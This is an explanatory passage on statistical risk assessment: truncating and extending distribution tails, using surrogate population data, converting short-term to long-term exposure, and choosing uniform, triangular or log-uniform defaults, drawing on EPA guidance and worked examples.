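The 1,500-pound person is more a reason to check the curve than to truncate it. The tap-water calculation that started the subject used a lognormal that puts two thirds of adults between 58 and 84 kilograms. On that curve, 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) is more than 12 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and in practice no simulation would draw it. For someone that heavy to turn up about once in 1,900 draws, the curve would have to put two thirds of adults between 35 and 140 kilograms. Truncating that curve at 680 kilograms would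 remove the absurd case but leave many adults who weigh 30 or 200 kilograms. This is consistent with one participant's view that the need to truncate is a sign of a very poor fit.

Other experts defended truncation. One said it clearly has a role when there is a strong scientific or engineering basis, and another gave the example of a room's air exchange rate, which has an upper limit. Before the meeting, Burmaster had said that although lognormals fit body weight, skin area and showering time very well, it is important to truncate them to exclude impossible values, such as showering for 25 hours a day.

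One expert dismissed the issue as "nitpicking" that could cause more problems than it solves. There are decent arguments for this view. If only one value in 10,000 lies beyond the plausible limit, a simulation of 3,000 draws has a 26% chance of including even one. An impossible water intake may also coincide with a low concentration and produce an ordinary dose. And high outputs do not usually require extreme inputs. In the tap-water calculation, the most likely way to reach the 99th percentile of dose is a concentration near its 97th percentile, an intake near its 90th and a body weight near its 30th.

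The first of these arguments is weaker now, because a million draws take almost no computing time and would include about 100 of the implausible values. Whether those values matter depends on which result the assessor uses. In an example in *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), EPA's manual for waste sites, water intake had an untruncated lognormal distribution and the absorbed fraction was limited to values from 0 to 1. Water intake had the highest ordinary correlation with the risk (0.64, against 0.58 for the absorbed fraction), but the absorbed fraction had the highest rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values (0.67, against 0.60 for water intake). The likely reason is that a few very high draws of water intake affect an ordinary correlation much more than a rank correlation.

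The lower tail can cause larger errors than the upper one when the model divides by the input. The 90 air-exchange measurements in EPA's issue paper have a mean of 0.68 changes per hour and a standard deviation of 0.49. A normal curve with those values puts 8% of rooms below zero. Cutting it at zero is correct because air exchange can't be negative, but the normal curve is still the wrong choice because it leaves many rooms with almost no air exchange. If the pollutant's concentration is inversely proportional to air exchange, the mean concentration under this truncated curve is infinite, and the simulated average won't converge no matter how many draws the assessor takes.

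### Adding a tail to a sample

The empirical distribution has the opposite fault, because it stops at the largest observation. As given earlier, the chance that the next N values include a new maximum after n observations is N/(N + n), because each of the N + n values is equally likely to be the largest. After 12 tests of a well, the chance that the next test sets a record is 1 in 13. On average, then, about 7.7% of the true distribution lies above the highest of 12 measurements, where the empirical distribution assigns no probability. The formula does not show how far above the highest measurement those values lie.

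Some assessors choose a maximum that seems plausible to them. For example, if the highest of 12 tests is 40 micrograms per litre, an assessor might spread one thirteenth of the probability evenly between 40 and the chosen maximum. If the maximum is 60, the 95th percentile is 47 and the 99th is 57. If the maximum is 200, the percentiles are 96 and 179. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assessor's opinion about the maximum.

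In the issue paper, EPA pointed out that assessors reason the same way when they truncate unbounded distributions to exclude men who weigh 15 kilograms or women taller than 2.5 metres. Assessors can use a judged maximum to extend the tail of an empirical distribution or to shorten that of a fitted one.

The other common extension is the exponential tail, which EPA took from a simulation textbook by Bratley, Fox and Schrage. Above a threshold u, set at the 90th or 95th percentile of the sample, the chance of exceeding x becomes

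p × e^(−(x − u)/b)

where p is the share of values above u and b is the average amount by which they exceed it. Choosing b this way preserves the sample's mean. The support comes from extreme value theory, which shows that for many distributions the excesses over a high threshold are roughly exponential.

EPA's lognormal is a useful test because its true tail is known. If the threshold is set at the 95th percentile, 609, values above the threshold exceed it by 460 on average.

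| Percentile | True lognormal | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 1,290 | 1,350 |
| 99.9th | 2,980 | 2,410 |
| 99.99th | 5,950 | 3,470 |

The approximation is good at the 99th percentile but 42% too low at the 99.99th. Even this test favors the approximation, because it uses the exact average excess. With a sample of 12, the average excess would have to be estimated from a single measurement, the only one in the top 10%.

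One expert in EPA's survey called such exponential tails arbitrary and added that a parametric curve might at least reflect an underlying mechanism. Another thought the tails would expose the analyst to a lot of criticism for no clear gain. A third liked the method but warned that some tails are very far from exponential.

Arbitrariness is a wider problem than these critics allowed. Another survey respondent argued that choosing an arbitrary maximum for sparse data is not necessarily more uncertain than taking the tail from a parametric formula, or truncating that formula at an arbitrary point. That seems right when the assessor knows of no mechanism that would justify a particular tail. An added tail also has the small advantage that anyone can see where the data end and the assumption begins.

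### When a limit is knowledge

In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA told assessors to consider the "physical or plausible range" of each variable. Some physical limits follow from the definition of the quantity, such as 1 for an absorbed fraction or 24 for the hours in a day. Others follow from a physical process, as with the starting concentration on the lettuce. A measurement beyond a physical limit must be wrong. A plausible limit is a judgment that higher values are too unlikely to consider, so an accurate measurement could exceed it and show that the judgment was wrong.

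Logical limits are certain but often too loose to help. For example, limiting daily shower time to 24 hours still allows a 20-hour shower. Judged limits can be safe when they lie far from any real value. Burmaster also wrote that nobody has ten square metres of skin, and it hardly matters whether the assessor cuts off the distribution at ten or at eight. Judged limits can cause errors when they fall where real values might occur. One workshop participant described an assessment that relied on a facility's operators to predict its contaminant releases. The operators left out occasional surges, which later proved to make up 20 to 30% of the distribution.

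Policy can also set a limit. Bruce Hope, of Oregon's environmental agency, told the workshop that the state regulated at the 90th percentile and considered decisions based on extremes such as the 99.9th potentially unreasonable. It had therefore truncated the upper ends of many of its exposure distributions. Hope asked for a discussion of how this affected their representativeness, and the concern was justified. Cutting EPA's lognormal at its 95th percentile lowers the 90th percentile, the figure the regulator means to use, from 409 to 320. A regulator who wants to ignore the extremes can leave the input distributions untruncated and read the 90th percentile from the output.

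Truncation matters most when a decision depends on rare values. In its manual for waste sites, EPA allowed decisions to be based on any percentile of risk from the 90th to the 99.9th, but warned that estimates at the high end of that range may be "neither accurate nor plausible". Truncating an input can make such an estimate look plausible, but it cannot make the estimate more accurate because it adds no information about the tail.

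Suppose that harm begins at 1,500 and the quantity follows EPA's lognormal. The chance of harm is about 0.7%, but cutting the distribution off at its 99th percentile, 1,290, makes it zero regardless of the data. Zero is correct if 1,290 is a physical limit, because the original curve then included impossible values. But if someone chose 1,290 because higher values looked odd, the assessor has simply assumed that harm cannot occur. Running the model with and without the cut shows whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the limit needs separate evidence.

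## Using data from a different population

An assessor who fits or truncates a curve assumes that the measurements describe the people being assessed. Usually they don't, and the assessor has to use surrogate data, meaning measurements from another population, place or time. Three of the five sessions at the 1998 workshop were about this problem. EPA recorded the participants' view that almost all the data in risk assessments are unrepresentative in at least one way. Frey thought new methods were needed slightly more for this problem than for choosing distributions.

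### Representative enough for what?

In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA defined representativeness as how characteristic a sample is of the population the assessor wants to draw conclusions about. Under an American national standard, it also depends on how "accurately and precisely" the data represent that population. One of the workshop's small groups replaced those words with "adequately". The experts generally came to prefer asking whether data were adequate, or useful and informative, for a stated purpose.

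They reasoned that data adequate for one purpose may be inadequate for another. One participant said that the few measurements of how much soil children swallow may be enough to estimate a mean but not a high percentile. Another group noted that corn oil blends many ears, so the assessor needs to know only how the average contamination varies from batch to batch. For people who eat single ears, a sample that missed the most contaminated ones could be badly misleading. The people under assessment also move away, age and change their habits, and one expert warned that an assessment matched too closely to today's residents would be precise only briefly.

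Whether data are "adequate" is largely a matter of judgment. The experts agreed that this is unavoidable but disagreed about how hard future guidance should try to limit it. Assessors can call almost any convenient data set adequate if they have not said which decision the data must support and how large an error would be acceptable for that decision. The group therefore wanted the problem clearly defined before any discussion of representativeness. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), which replaced guidelines from 1992, also puts more emphasis on formal planning and problem formulation.

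A survey can also misrepresent the population it was meant to describe. In a survey of recreational fishing, the most enthusiastic anglers may be the most likely to reply, and they may exaggerate the size of their catch. Burmaster contrasted height and weight data, which trained staff collect using calibrated instruments, with dietary surveys that ask people to recall what they ate over three days. Nobody knows how accurate those memories are, so even a well-chosen national sample may give a poor distribution for diet.

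### How the two populations can be related

An EPA issue paper on representativeness compares the population of concern with the surrogate population by people, place and period. The table gives the paper's examples, with the population of concern before "from" and the source of the data after it.

| Relationship | People | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The populations are the same | US residents, from US residents | US, from US | 1998, from 1998 |
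| The population of concern is a subset that the data identify | US children, from US residents with ages recorded | Northeast, from a US survey with regions recorded | Summer 1998, from 1998 data with seasons recorded |
| The population of concern is a subset that the data do not identify | Asthmatic US children, from US residents | Areas near hazardous waste sites, from a US survey | Smoggy days in 1998, from all of 1998 |
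| The surrogate covers only part of the population of concern | US residents, from US adults | US, from Chicago | A lifetime, from two summer weeks |
| The populations do not overlap | US children, from US adults | US, from the Netherlands | Future years, from 1996 |

When the data identify which people belong to the subset of interest, the assessor can use their data alone as a direct sample, provided there are enough of them. For example, a national food survey might support an estimate of tap-water intake in the Southwest. It would probably not work for copper smelter workers, because the survey does not identify them and they may drink far more than their neighbours.

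One data set can fall in different rows of the table for different characteristics. The 1977–78 food survey, which most published work still relied on in 1998, covered the right country but predated the growth in bottled water and organic food. EPA suggested comparing several such surveys to find a trend and extending it to the present. Old data are still a problem, as EPA's web page for its handbook of exposure data still gives food surveys from 1994–1996 and 1998 as examples of suitable sources for the general population.

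In all but the top two rows, the assessor has to judge how the missing people, places or years would differ from those in the data. EPA considered this easier for the mean and the relative spread than for a particular percentile. It proposed having several assessors guess these values independently, then using a sensitivity analysis to test whether their disagreements matter.

### Reweighting by subgroup

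If both populations have known proportions of, say, children and adults, the assessor can correct for a difference in those proportions. The adjusted mean is

mean = P₁x̄₁ + P₂x̄₂ + … + P_Gx̄_G

where P_g is the share of the population of concern in group g and x̄_g is the surrogate sample's mean for that group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor has a national survey of water intake and needs a distribution for a retirement town.

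| Age group | Mean intake (litres per day) | Share of survey | Share of town | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.7 | 25% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Adults under 65 | 1.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Adults 65 and over | 1.4 | 15% | 50% | 3.33 |

The survey's own mean is 1.11 litres, and the adjusted mean for the town is 0.07 + 0.48 + 0.70 = 1.25 litres.

The same averaging works for the share of people above a fixed intake, but not for a percentile. To estimate a percentile, the assessor needs the individual measurements and gives each person in group g a weight of P_g ÷ p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the sample. The assessor can then use the weighted sample as an empirical distribution or fit a curve to it. If the assessor knows the town's proportions by age and by sex separately, but not in combination, they can use a related procedure called raking.

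When only summaries are available, EPA recommended estimating the variance by averaging the groups' standard deviations and squaring the result. This is needlessly inaccurate because it ignores the differences between the group means, so it never overestimates the variance and usually underestimates it. The exact variance is the weighted average of each group's variance plus the squared distance of its mean from the overall mean, and the assessor already has these numbers. If the three standard deviations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 litres, EPA's method gives a standard deviation of 0.58 litres for the town, and the exact formula gives 0.62.

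Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. People aged 65 and over are 15% of the sample but now get half the weight, so a survey of 1,000 people estimates the town's mean about as precisely as a direct sample of 500 would.

The larger weakness is the assumption that people in the same group behave alike in both populations. If the town is in a desert, its older residents probably drink more than older people nationally, and reweighting by age will not reveal this difference. The grouping variable, or covariate, also has to affect the quantity being estimated. One expert pointed out that an all-female sample does not matter when estimating soil ingestion if men and women swallow the same amount.

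Regression extends the idea to several covariates at once. One participant had fitted a model to arsenic concentrations in American public water supplies, and it could predict the distribution for a group of supplies with known characteristics. The model kept the residuals, which are the variation left unexplained by the covariates. Assessors often drop them and use only the predicted averages, which makes the distribution too narrow. One expert said this could make a tenfold difference when scaling between body weight and skin area.

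### From a few days to a lifetime

Many surveys measure people for one to three days, while the harm from a chemical may depend on exposure over years. Daily measurements have the same population average as yearly averages but a wider spread, because a person's high and low days partly cancel over a year. An assessor who treats one-day measurements as yearly averages will make the upper tail too long.

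Wallace, Duan and Ziegenfus (1994), in *Can Long‐Term Exposure Distributions Be Predicted from Short‐Term Measurements?*, offered a correction that needs as few as two visits to the same population. The Duan–Wallace model, as EPA called it, splits the variance of the logarithm of exposure into a long-term part, from lasting differences between people, and a short-term part, from day-to-day changes. For averages over M days, the variance is

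V(M) = V_long + ln[1 + (e^(V_short) − 1) ÷ M]

The formula can be understood by treating each day's exposure as a person's long-term level multiplied by a random daily factor. The variance of that factor, divided by the square of its mean, is e^(V_short) − 1. Averaging M independent days divides this ratio by M, and the logarithm converts the result back to the log scale. The lasting differences between people do not average out, so V_long does not change.

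With two measurements per person, the assessor calculates V(1) from single days and V(2) from each person's two-day average. Solving the formula for the two parts gives

V_short = −ln[2e^(V(2) − V(1)) − 1] and V_long = V(1) − V_short

Suppose the mean exposure is 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air, V(1) is 1.0 and V(2) is 0.7. Then V_short is 0.73 and V_long is 0.27. If the averages are lognormal, as the model assumes, the distributions are as follows.

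| | Single days | Averages over 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 95th percentile | 31 | 21 |
| 99th percentile | 62 | 29 |

The adjustment more than halves the 99th percentile, a bigger change than many choices between curves would make.

The model cannot be exactly right, because averages of lognormal quantities are not lognormal, but it has done well in a demanding test. Wallace and Williams (2005), in *Validation of a Method for Estimating Long‐Term Exposures Based on Short‐Term Measurements*, used fine-particle measurements from 37 people, with up to 28 per person over a year. They picked two single-day distributions at random, predicted the long-term distribution from them and compared it with the real one. The precision was about 10% for the geometric mean and the geometric standard deviation, and between 19% and 48% for the 99th percentile, with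 no obvious bias. Most of the distributions had failed a chi-square test for lognormality, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

Occasionally the method gave no estimate, and Wallace and Williams had to draw another pair of days. The formula for V_short has no solution when V(2) is at least 0.69 below V(1), which can happen by chance in a small sample.

The most important assumption is stationarity, meaning that the process producing the exposures is the same outside the study period as within it. Wallace and colleagues required measurements that span the seasons. Two visits in the same hot week would tend to give similar readings, and the model would treat the effect of the weather as a lasting difference between people. EPA considered extrapolating from the study period to a much longer one far less defensible than extrapolating from days to the study period.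 Wallace and Williams tested only the latter. Over a lifetime people change jobs, homes and habits, and a year of measurements cannot show how much. Applying the model to each age group separately and combining the results may help, but it still assumes that today's 30-year-olds will live at 60 as today's 60-year-olds do.

### When to adjust, and in which direction

Every extrapolation adds assumptions, so the experts did not want assessors to adjust data routinely. One of them proposed that assessors first check whether they can bound the effect of the mismatch, and then whether the bias is conservative, meaning that it overstates the risk. If either is true, no adjustment is needed. Otherwise they should try a simple model and, if that fails, collect more data where possible. Other participants added that bounding the effect is enough only if the decision would be the same anywhere in the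 range. The same condition applies to choosing between plausible curves.

The experts debated the step about conservative bias more vigorously. One argued that extrapolating in a way that fails to protect public health is against the public interest, and that assessors should lean towards caution and tell the decision-maker they have done so. Another replied that applying conservative assumptions blindly leads to poor decisions. An agency that overstates one risk may spend money controlling it while neglecting a worse one, so being cautious in each assessment is not necessarily cautious overall. Most of the group eventually favoured aiming for accuracy and leaving any safety margin to the decision-maker as an explicit policy, although Frey noted that individual views still differed.

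The case for accuracy seems stronger. A decision-maker can add a margin to an unbiased estimate, but cannot easily remove margins of unknown size that the assessor has built into several inputs. "Conservative" may also not have a single meaning for a whole distribution. In the air-pollution example, unadjusted single-day data overstate the 95th percentile of yearly exposure by half and understate the median by 30%, so using them is cautious for the most exposed people but not for the typical person.

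### When a surrogate is usable

These methods all require the assessor to say how the two populations differ and in which direction the difference biases the result. If the assessor can do this, the surrogate is usable even if the size of the bias is uncertain. The same requirement applies to food surveys and to the surrogates proposed for AI risk.

Robert Blaisdell, of California's environmental health agency, discussed where the agency's distribution of fish consumption among Santa Monica Bay anglers could be used as a surrogate. It resembled a distribution from the Great Lakes, apart from differences that the survey methods could explain, so using it for another large body of water was plausible. Small lakes and ponds produce fewer fish, so the distribution would overestimate consumption there, and Blaisdell suggested multiplying it by a fraction chosen for the site.

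The agency also needed to know how long people live near sources of air pollution, but most of the available data described the general population, and people near these sources may be poorer than average. Blaisdell suspected that low-income homeowners stay much longer than other people, while some low-income renters move more often. Without knowing the mix of owners and renters, the assessor cannot tell whether the general figures are too high or too low. The agency proposed not using a distribution for length of residence.

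Data from a population that does not overlap with the target population can still be useful if the two share covariates. Dutch data on water intake might be usable for the United States if the survey recorded age, body weight and outdoor temperature, because an assessor could reweight the data by all three and reason about any remaining differences. If the two populations have no known covariates in common, the assessor has nothing to reweight by and no grounds for expecting the true values to be higher or lower. Widening the distribution does not solve this, because the assessor would have to guess how much to widen it. Blaisdell thought that in many such cases frankly admitting ignorance would be more credible than trying to quantify it.

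## Uniform, triangular and log-uniform defaults

An assessor with no measurements and no usable surrogate may still be able to rule out values below a and above b, based on physical limits or experience with similar things, and someone may be willing to name a most likely value. The assessor then usually picks a simple distribution that needs only those two or three numbers. But the distribution also assigns an exact probability to every part of the range, and the assessor has no evidence for those probabilities.

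### What each shape assumes

| Distribution | Density between a and b | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 ÷ (b − a) | (a + b) ÷ 2 | (b − a)² ÷ 12 |
| Triangular, with most likely value m | Rises in a straight line from 0 at a to 2 ÷ (b − a) at m, then falls in a straight line to 0 at b | (a + m + b) ÷ 3 | (a² + m² + b² − am − ab − mb) ÷ 18 |
| Log-uniform | 1 ÷ [x ln(b ÷ a)] | (b − a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a) | (b² − a²) ÷ [2 ln(b ÷ a)] − mean² |

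All three densities are zero outside the range.

An assessor who chooses a uniform distribution claims that intervals of equal width within the range are equally likely. On a range from 0 to 100, a value between 10 and 20 is as likely as one between 80 and 90. Under a log-uniform distribution, intervals are equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The logarithm of the quantity is uniformly distributed, so the range cannot start at zero, which has no logarithm.

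The triangular distribution assumes more than the uniform: values become steadily less likely on either side of the mode, m, and the end points are practically impossible. Its variance is at most two thirds of the uniform's on the same range, and exactly half when the mode is at the midpoint, so an assessor who guesses a midpoint mode halves the variance. Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, objected to assuming a midpoint mode when only the limits are known, because the data do not support it.

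In a report for SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, Mishra recommended the uniform distribution when physical arguments, expert knowledge or past data give a range but don't show which values in it are more likely, and the log-uniform when that range covers several powers of ten. The examples come from the American repository project at Yucca Mountain, where analysts used a uniform distribution for the number of farms in the area and a triangular one for the percentage of fuel cladding that had already failed.

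### One range, four answers

Suppose an engineer knows only that a valve's annual probability of failure is between 0.0001 and 0.1. A colleague suggests 0.001 as the most likely value. The table includes the log-triangular distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity has a triangular distribution.

| Distribution of the yearly failure probability | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that it is below 1% |
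|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Triangular, mode 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 7.8% | 18% |
| Log-uniform | 1.4% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 67% |
| Log-triangular, mode 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 83% |

To find the chance that the valve fails next year, the engineer needs only the mean failure probability. The mean is three and a half times as high under the uniform as under the log-uniform, and the median is about 16 times as high. If the yearly probability stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 38% under the uniform, 27% under the triangular and 12% under the log-uniform.

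The triangular row is the odd one because only 0.9% of the distribution lies below the mode. An engineer who uses it is saying that 0.1% is the most likely value but that the true value is almost certainly higher. The mean is a third of the sum of the three numbers, and the upper limit supplies 3.33 of its 3.37 percentage points, so changing the mode from 0.1% to 0.01% would hardly affect the result. The colleague's opinion therefore contributes little beyond the choice of a triangle. It has more influence in the log-triangular, which has a third of its probability below 0.1%.

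The limits also affect the mean differently in each distribution. Raising the upper limit from 10% to 20% would double the uniform's mean to 10% and raise the log-uniform's from 1.4% to 2.6%. Lowering the bottom limit from 0.01% to 0.0001% leaves the uniform's mean at 5.0% but reduces the log-uniform's to 0.9%. An engineer who lowers the bottom limit of a log-uniform only to reflect greater uncertainty about the valve's reliability therefore makes the valve appear safer.

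Before Mishra's study, SKB had used an even cruder default. For many inputs it had only a reasonable value and a pessimistic one, and its analysts gave these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With a reasonable value of 0.1% and a pessimistic value of 10%, the mean failure probability would be 1.1%. This default is at least openly arbitrary, since a two-point distribution is unlikely to be mistaken for a description of the evidence.

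### What EPA allowed

The strictest rule came from Region III, EPA's office for the mid-Atlantic states. In *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, the region told assessors to use peer-reviewed literature and site data whenever possible. It accepted professional judgment "only as a last resort", and assessors who relied on it had to use a triangular or uniform distribution. All assessors had to list the input distributions and their sources in a work plan before running the simulation, and the region would reject any simulation it had not approved beforehand. The document seems to predate the 1997 principles, since it describes 1992 guidance as recent, but EPA still posts it.

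The region gave no reason for allowing those two shapes. A plausible one is that a reviewer can see all their assumptions at a glance, whereas a lognormal based on judgment might look as though it had been fitted to data. Read literally, the rule excludes the log-uniform, so an assessor with the valve's range would have to use a distribution with a mean of at least 3.3%, the lowest a triangular distribution on that range can have.

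In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA was more permissive about shapes and more specific about their purpose. When acceptable data are missing, or the study is mainly for screening, the assessor may set a range based on what is physically plausible and then assume a uniform, log-uniform, triangular or log-triangular distribution. This can help show which inputs most influence the result. EPA warned that using these shapes without data is controversial, though it did not describe the controversy. It also told assessors to avoid ranges that are too narrow or unreasonably wide, because the range of the output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes. The inputs need more care if the shape of the output has to be accurate.

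The same document advises choosing the widest family consistent with the assessor's knowledge. This is a sensible warning against unearned precision, but it does not always identify a single distribution. For the valve, the uniform has the larger standard deviation (2.9 percentage points against 2.3), but the log-uniform is about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. Either could be called the widest, and the mean is 5.0% for the uniform and 1.4% for the log-uniform. EPA also advises testing whether the conclusions change with the shape of the distribution, and that advice is more useful here.

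EPA's 2001 Superfund manual for waste sites includes a table for choosing a distribution in its appendices, the first of which is *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001). An assessor with a minimum and a maximum starts with a uniform distribution, and one who also has a mode starts with a triangular distribution. EPA based these pairings partly on the maximum-entropy rule, a general principle for choosing distributions from limited knowledge. It called both distributions "rough" models and thought chemical or biological processes were unlikely to produce either. Its examples were the ventilation rate of a house for the uniform and the size of shower droplets for the triangular.

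EPA described these as preliminary distributions, mainly for finding the inputs worth studying further, and said the choices were not fixed rules. If several distributions remain plausible, the manual strongly recommends running a separate simulation for each, and advises against assigning them made-up probabilities and mixing them in one run. For the valve, an even mixture of the uniform and the log-uniform has a mean of 3.2%, which matches neither distribution's mean and hides how far apart the two means are.

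### Studies of how much the shape matters

Region III warned that the tails of a Monte Carlo result are very sensitive to the shapes of the input distributions, while the *Guiding Principles* emphasize their ranges. These can both be true, because the lowest and highest possible outputs depend only on the limits of the inputs, but the 95th percentile also depends on how much probability lies near those limits.

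Hamed and Bedient (1997), in *On the Effect of Probability-Distributions of Input Variables in Public-Health Risk Assessment*, reworked a published calculation of the cancer risk from swallowing soil contaminated with benzene, giving the uncertain inputs normal, lognormal and uniform distributions in turn. They approximated the chance that the risk would exceed a threshold from the most likely combination of inputs that reaches it. The choice of distribution shape had a moderate effect when the threshold was the median of the original risk distribution, and a much greater effect when it was the 95th percentile, where regulators are more likely to set it.

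A uniform distribution never goes more than 1.73 standard deviations above its mean, whereas a normal distribution does so 4% of the time. Replacing a normal distribution with a uniform one of the same mean and standard deviation therefore removes the upper tail.

Haas (1997), in *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, compared the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions, all of which have a long upper tail. The upper tails differed less when the standard deviation was smaller than the mean. Two of the four families, each with a mean of 1, give an idea of the sizes involved:

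| Standard deviation | 95th percentile, lognormal | 95th percentile, gamma | 99.9th percentile, lognormal | 99.9th percentile, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

With the larger standard deviation, the gamma is higher at the 95th percentile and the lognormal is higher at the 99.9th, so neither is the more cautious choice at every percentile. Haas also found that it takes more than 200 samples to tell the families apart reliably when the spread is this large. The choice of shape therefore matters most in cases where a small sample can't reliably identify it.

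The Superfund manual gives a more dramatic example, in which EPA fitted a beta and a lognormal distribution to the same published percentiles of how much soil young children swallow in a day. The medians were 44 milligrams for the beta and 31 for the lognormal, but the 99th percentiles were 322 and 3,346, compared with a published value of 225. EPA preferred the beta, which has an upper limit.

However, the Superfund manual cites simulation experiments from 1992 and 1994 in which the shapes of the input distributions had little effect, even on the tails of the risk distribution, as long as their means and variances stayed the same. Mishra reports a similar rule from a 1996 study by Hoffman. The choice of distribution makes very little difference, except for extreme values, if an input's standard deviation is no more than 30% of its mean. Above 30%, Hoffman recommended distributions on a logarithmic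 scale.

These findings are less useful to someone who knows only a range. The mean and variance can be held constant when there are data to estimate them from, but with only two limits, changing the shape changes both, as it does for the valve. Hoffman's 30% rule is also restrictive. A uniform distribution meets it only if the upper limit is less than about 3.2 times the lower one, and the valve's limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

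The shape may also deserve more attention than correlations between inputs, which assessors worry about more. In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (1995), Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg concluded that the choice of input distributions probably affects the result more than whether those correlations are included.

An analyst can sometimes test another shape without running another simulation. Mishra describes a method from 1980 that keeps the calculated outputs and changes their weights. In the simplest version, each run's weight is the new density of its input divided by the old one. To change the distribution of the valve's failure probability from uniform to log-uniform, the engineer would give a run with a probability of 0.1% a hundred times the weight of a run with 10%. This saves computing time when a model is slow, but it works poorly when the original simulation has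 few runs in the region that now matters. By the usual rule of thumb, 10,000 reweighted uniform draws are equivalent to only about 480 direct draws from the log-uniform. Reweighting also gives no information about values outside the original range.

### Hard limits, invented modes and false precision

Most objections to these defaults concern the numbers that go into them. A value just outside the limits has zero probability. That is correct for physical limits, but limits are often guesses, and people tend to guess too narrow a range. A triangular distribution makes the problem worse because it gives little probability to values near the ends. The top tenth of the valve's range has a 10% chance under the uniform distribution but only a 1% chance under the triangular distribution with its mode at 0.1%.

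Someone asked for the mode, or most likely value, may instead give an average, a typical value or the figure from the last report. These can be far apart for a skewed quantity, but whichever is given becomes the peak of the triangle. The person may also be thinking on a logarithmic scale, as people often do with small probabilities. The same answer of 0.1% then produces a mean of 3.4% or 0.6%, depending on whether the assessor draws the triangle on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

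EPA warned in the Superfund manual that replacing a single number with a distribution can wrongly suggest that the assessor knows more. A reader who sees a 95th percentile of 7.8% for the valve may reasonably assume that it came from observations. Writing "somewhere between 0.01% and 10%" instead would avoid that impression.

Some analysts prefer the PERT-beta distribution, a smooth curve that uses the same three numbers as the triangle. It comes from project planning, where C. E. Clark described it in 1962 as a model of how long an activity takes. It is a beta distribution stretched to run from a to b, with a mean of

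(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

and, in the usual version, a variance of (mean − a)(b − mean) ÷ 7. The mode counts four times as much as either limit, so a badly judged limit does less damage than in a triangle. For the valve, the mean is 1.7%, the median 1.4% and the 95th percentile 4.6%. The gain depends entirely on having a good mode. The factor of four is a convention, and an assessor who made up the mode has now given the invention more weight and obtained a narrower distribution. The smoother curve looks more natural, but that is hardly a reason to believe it.

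### The screening defence

Crude defaults are easiest to justify when the analyst intends to replace them. Mishra recommends a two-step procedure from Helton's 1993 work on radioactive waste. The analyst first gives every uncertain input a uniform distribution, or a log-uniform one if its range is wide, and runs the model to see which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the result. The analyst then spends time and money on better distributions for those few inputs and runs the model again. Studying every input carefully is impractical when there are dozens, and a rough ranking is a better way than habit to choose which ones to study.

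Hamed and Bedient's results support this use. Switching between normal, lognormal and uniform distributions changed how sensitive the risk was to each input, but not the inputs' order of importance. An assessor could have used any of the three to decide what to study next, even though the three gave different 95th percentiles.

That was one case study, and the order of the inputs can change when ranges are very wide. Suppose the engineer multiplies the valve's failure probability by the size of the resulting leak, which has a log-uniform distribution whose limits differ by a factor of 100. If the failure probability is uniform, it accounts for 35% of the variance in the logarithm of the product, and the engineer would study leaks first. With a log-uniform distribution, that share rises to 69%, and the engineer would study valves first. Helton's procedure would use the log-uniform distribution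 because the failure probability has such a wide range. Region III's rule forbids this, so the engineer might spend the research budget on the wrong input.

Screening also cannot correct a bad range. If the engineer has set the upper limit on the valve's failure probability too low, that input may look unimportant and never be examined more closely. EPA's warning about overly narrow ranges therefore applies even when nobody will use the screening result for a decision. Where a range is in doubt, the engineer can repeat the screening with wider limits and keep any input that is important in either run.

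The defence no longer holds if a default distribution is still used in the final calculation. This can easily happen when screening identifies an important input that turns out to be impossible to measure. The assessor then knows that the answer depends heavily on a distribution chosen for convenience. For the valve, it would be more honest to report that the mean failure probability is 5.0% under one assumption and 1.4% under the other than to choose between them. If the regulator's limit is 10%, the choice makes no difference because both values are below it.

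## The maximum-entropy rule

The engineer with the valve could defend a uniform distribution about as well as a log-uniform one and had no principle for choosing between them. The maximum-entropy rule is the best-known attempt to supply such a principle. The assessor writes down everything known about a quantity as mathematical constraints, then chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy that satisfies them. If this works, two assessors with the same information will always arrive at the same distribution.

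### Entropy and Jaynes's rule

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, introduced this kind of entropy in 1948 to measure the information in messages. For a quantity with n possible values, whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest, at ln n, when all n values are equally likely. Four equally likely values have an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. Shannon proved that, apart from a constant factor, the entropy formula is the only one that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely values, and gives the same total whether someone learns the value all at once or in stages.

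The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned this measure into a rule for choosing probabilities. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) described the distribution with the greatest entropy as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The missing information was about physical systems with vast numbers of particles, and Jaynes showed that physicists' usual methods of calculation follow from the rule.

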